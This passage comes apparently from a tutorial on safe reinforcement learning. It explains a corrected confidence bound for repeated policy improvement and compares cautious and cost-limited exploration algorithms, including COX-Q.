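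Each round is another chance to adopt a bad policy. The 2015 paper put the chance of ever doing so at no more than $2\delta$, however many rounds there were. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. With $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 100 percent after 20 rounds and so gives no guarantee. A designer who plans 20 rounds and wants a total risk of 5 percent can allow a risk of 0.25 percent per round. Showing that the violation rate is below 5 percent then takes about 120 clean episodes per round instead of 60, by the clean-record calculation.

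Daedalus is slow because it never deliberately tries anything that hasn't passed a test. Li and Kooij's COX-Q, an online algorithm that reuses old experience, allows more exploration. It favours actions that might turn out better than expected, but limits the estimated cost of exploring them and keeps its value estimates conservative. The limit depends on the cost critic, so if the critic's estimate for Ledge is zero, COX-Q may well try it. But unlike a filter or a frozen policy, the agent then records the cost and can correct the critic. For hazards that do lasting damage, the operator would want that first visit to happen under supervision, as in the deliberate collisions that Thananjeyan and colleagues used to train their recovery policy.
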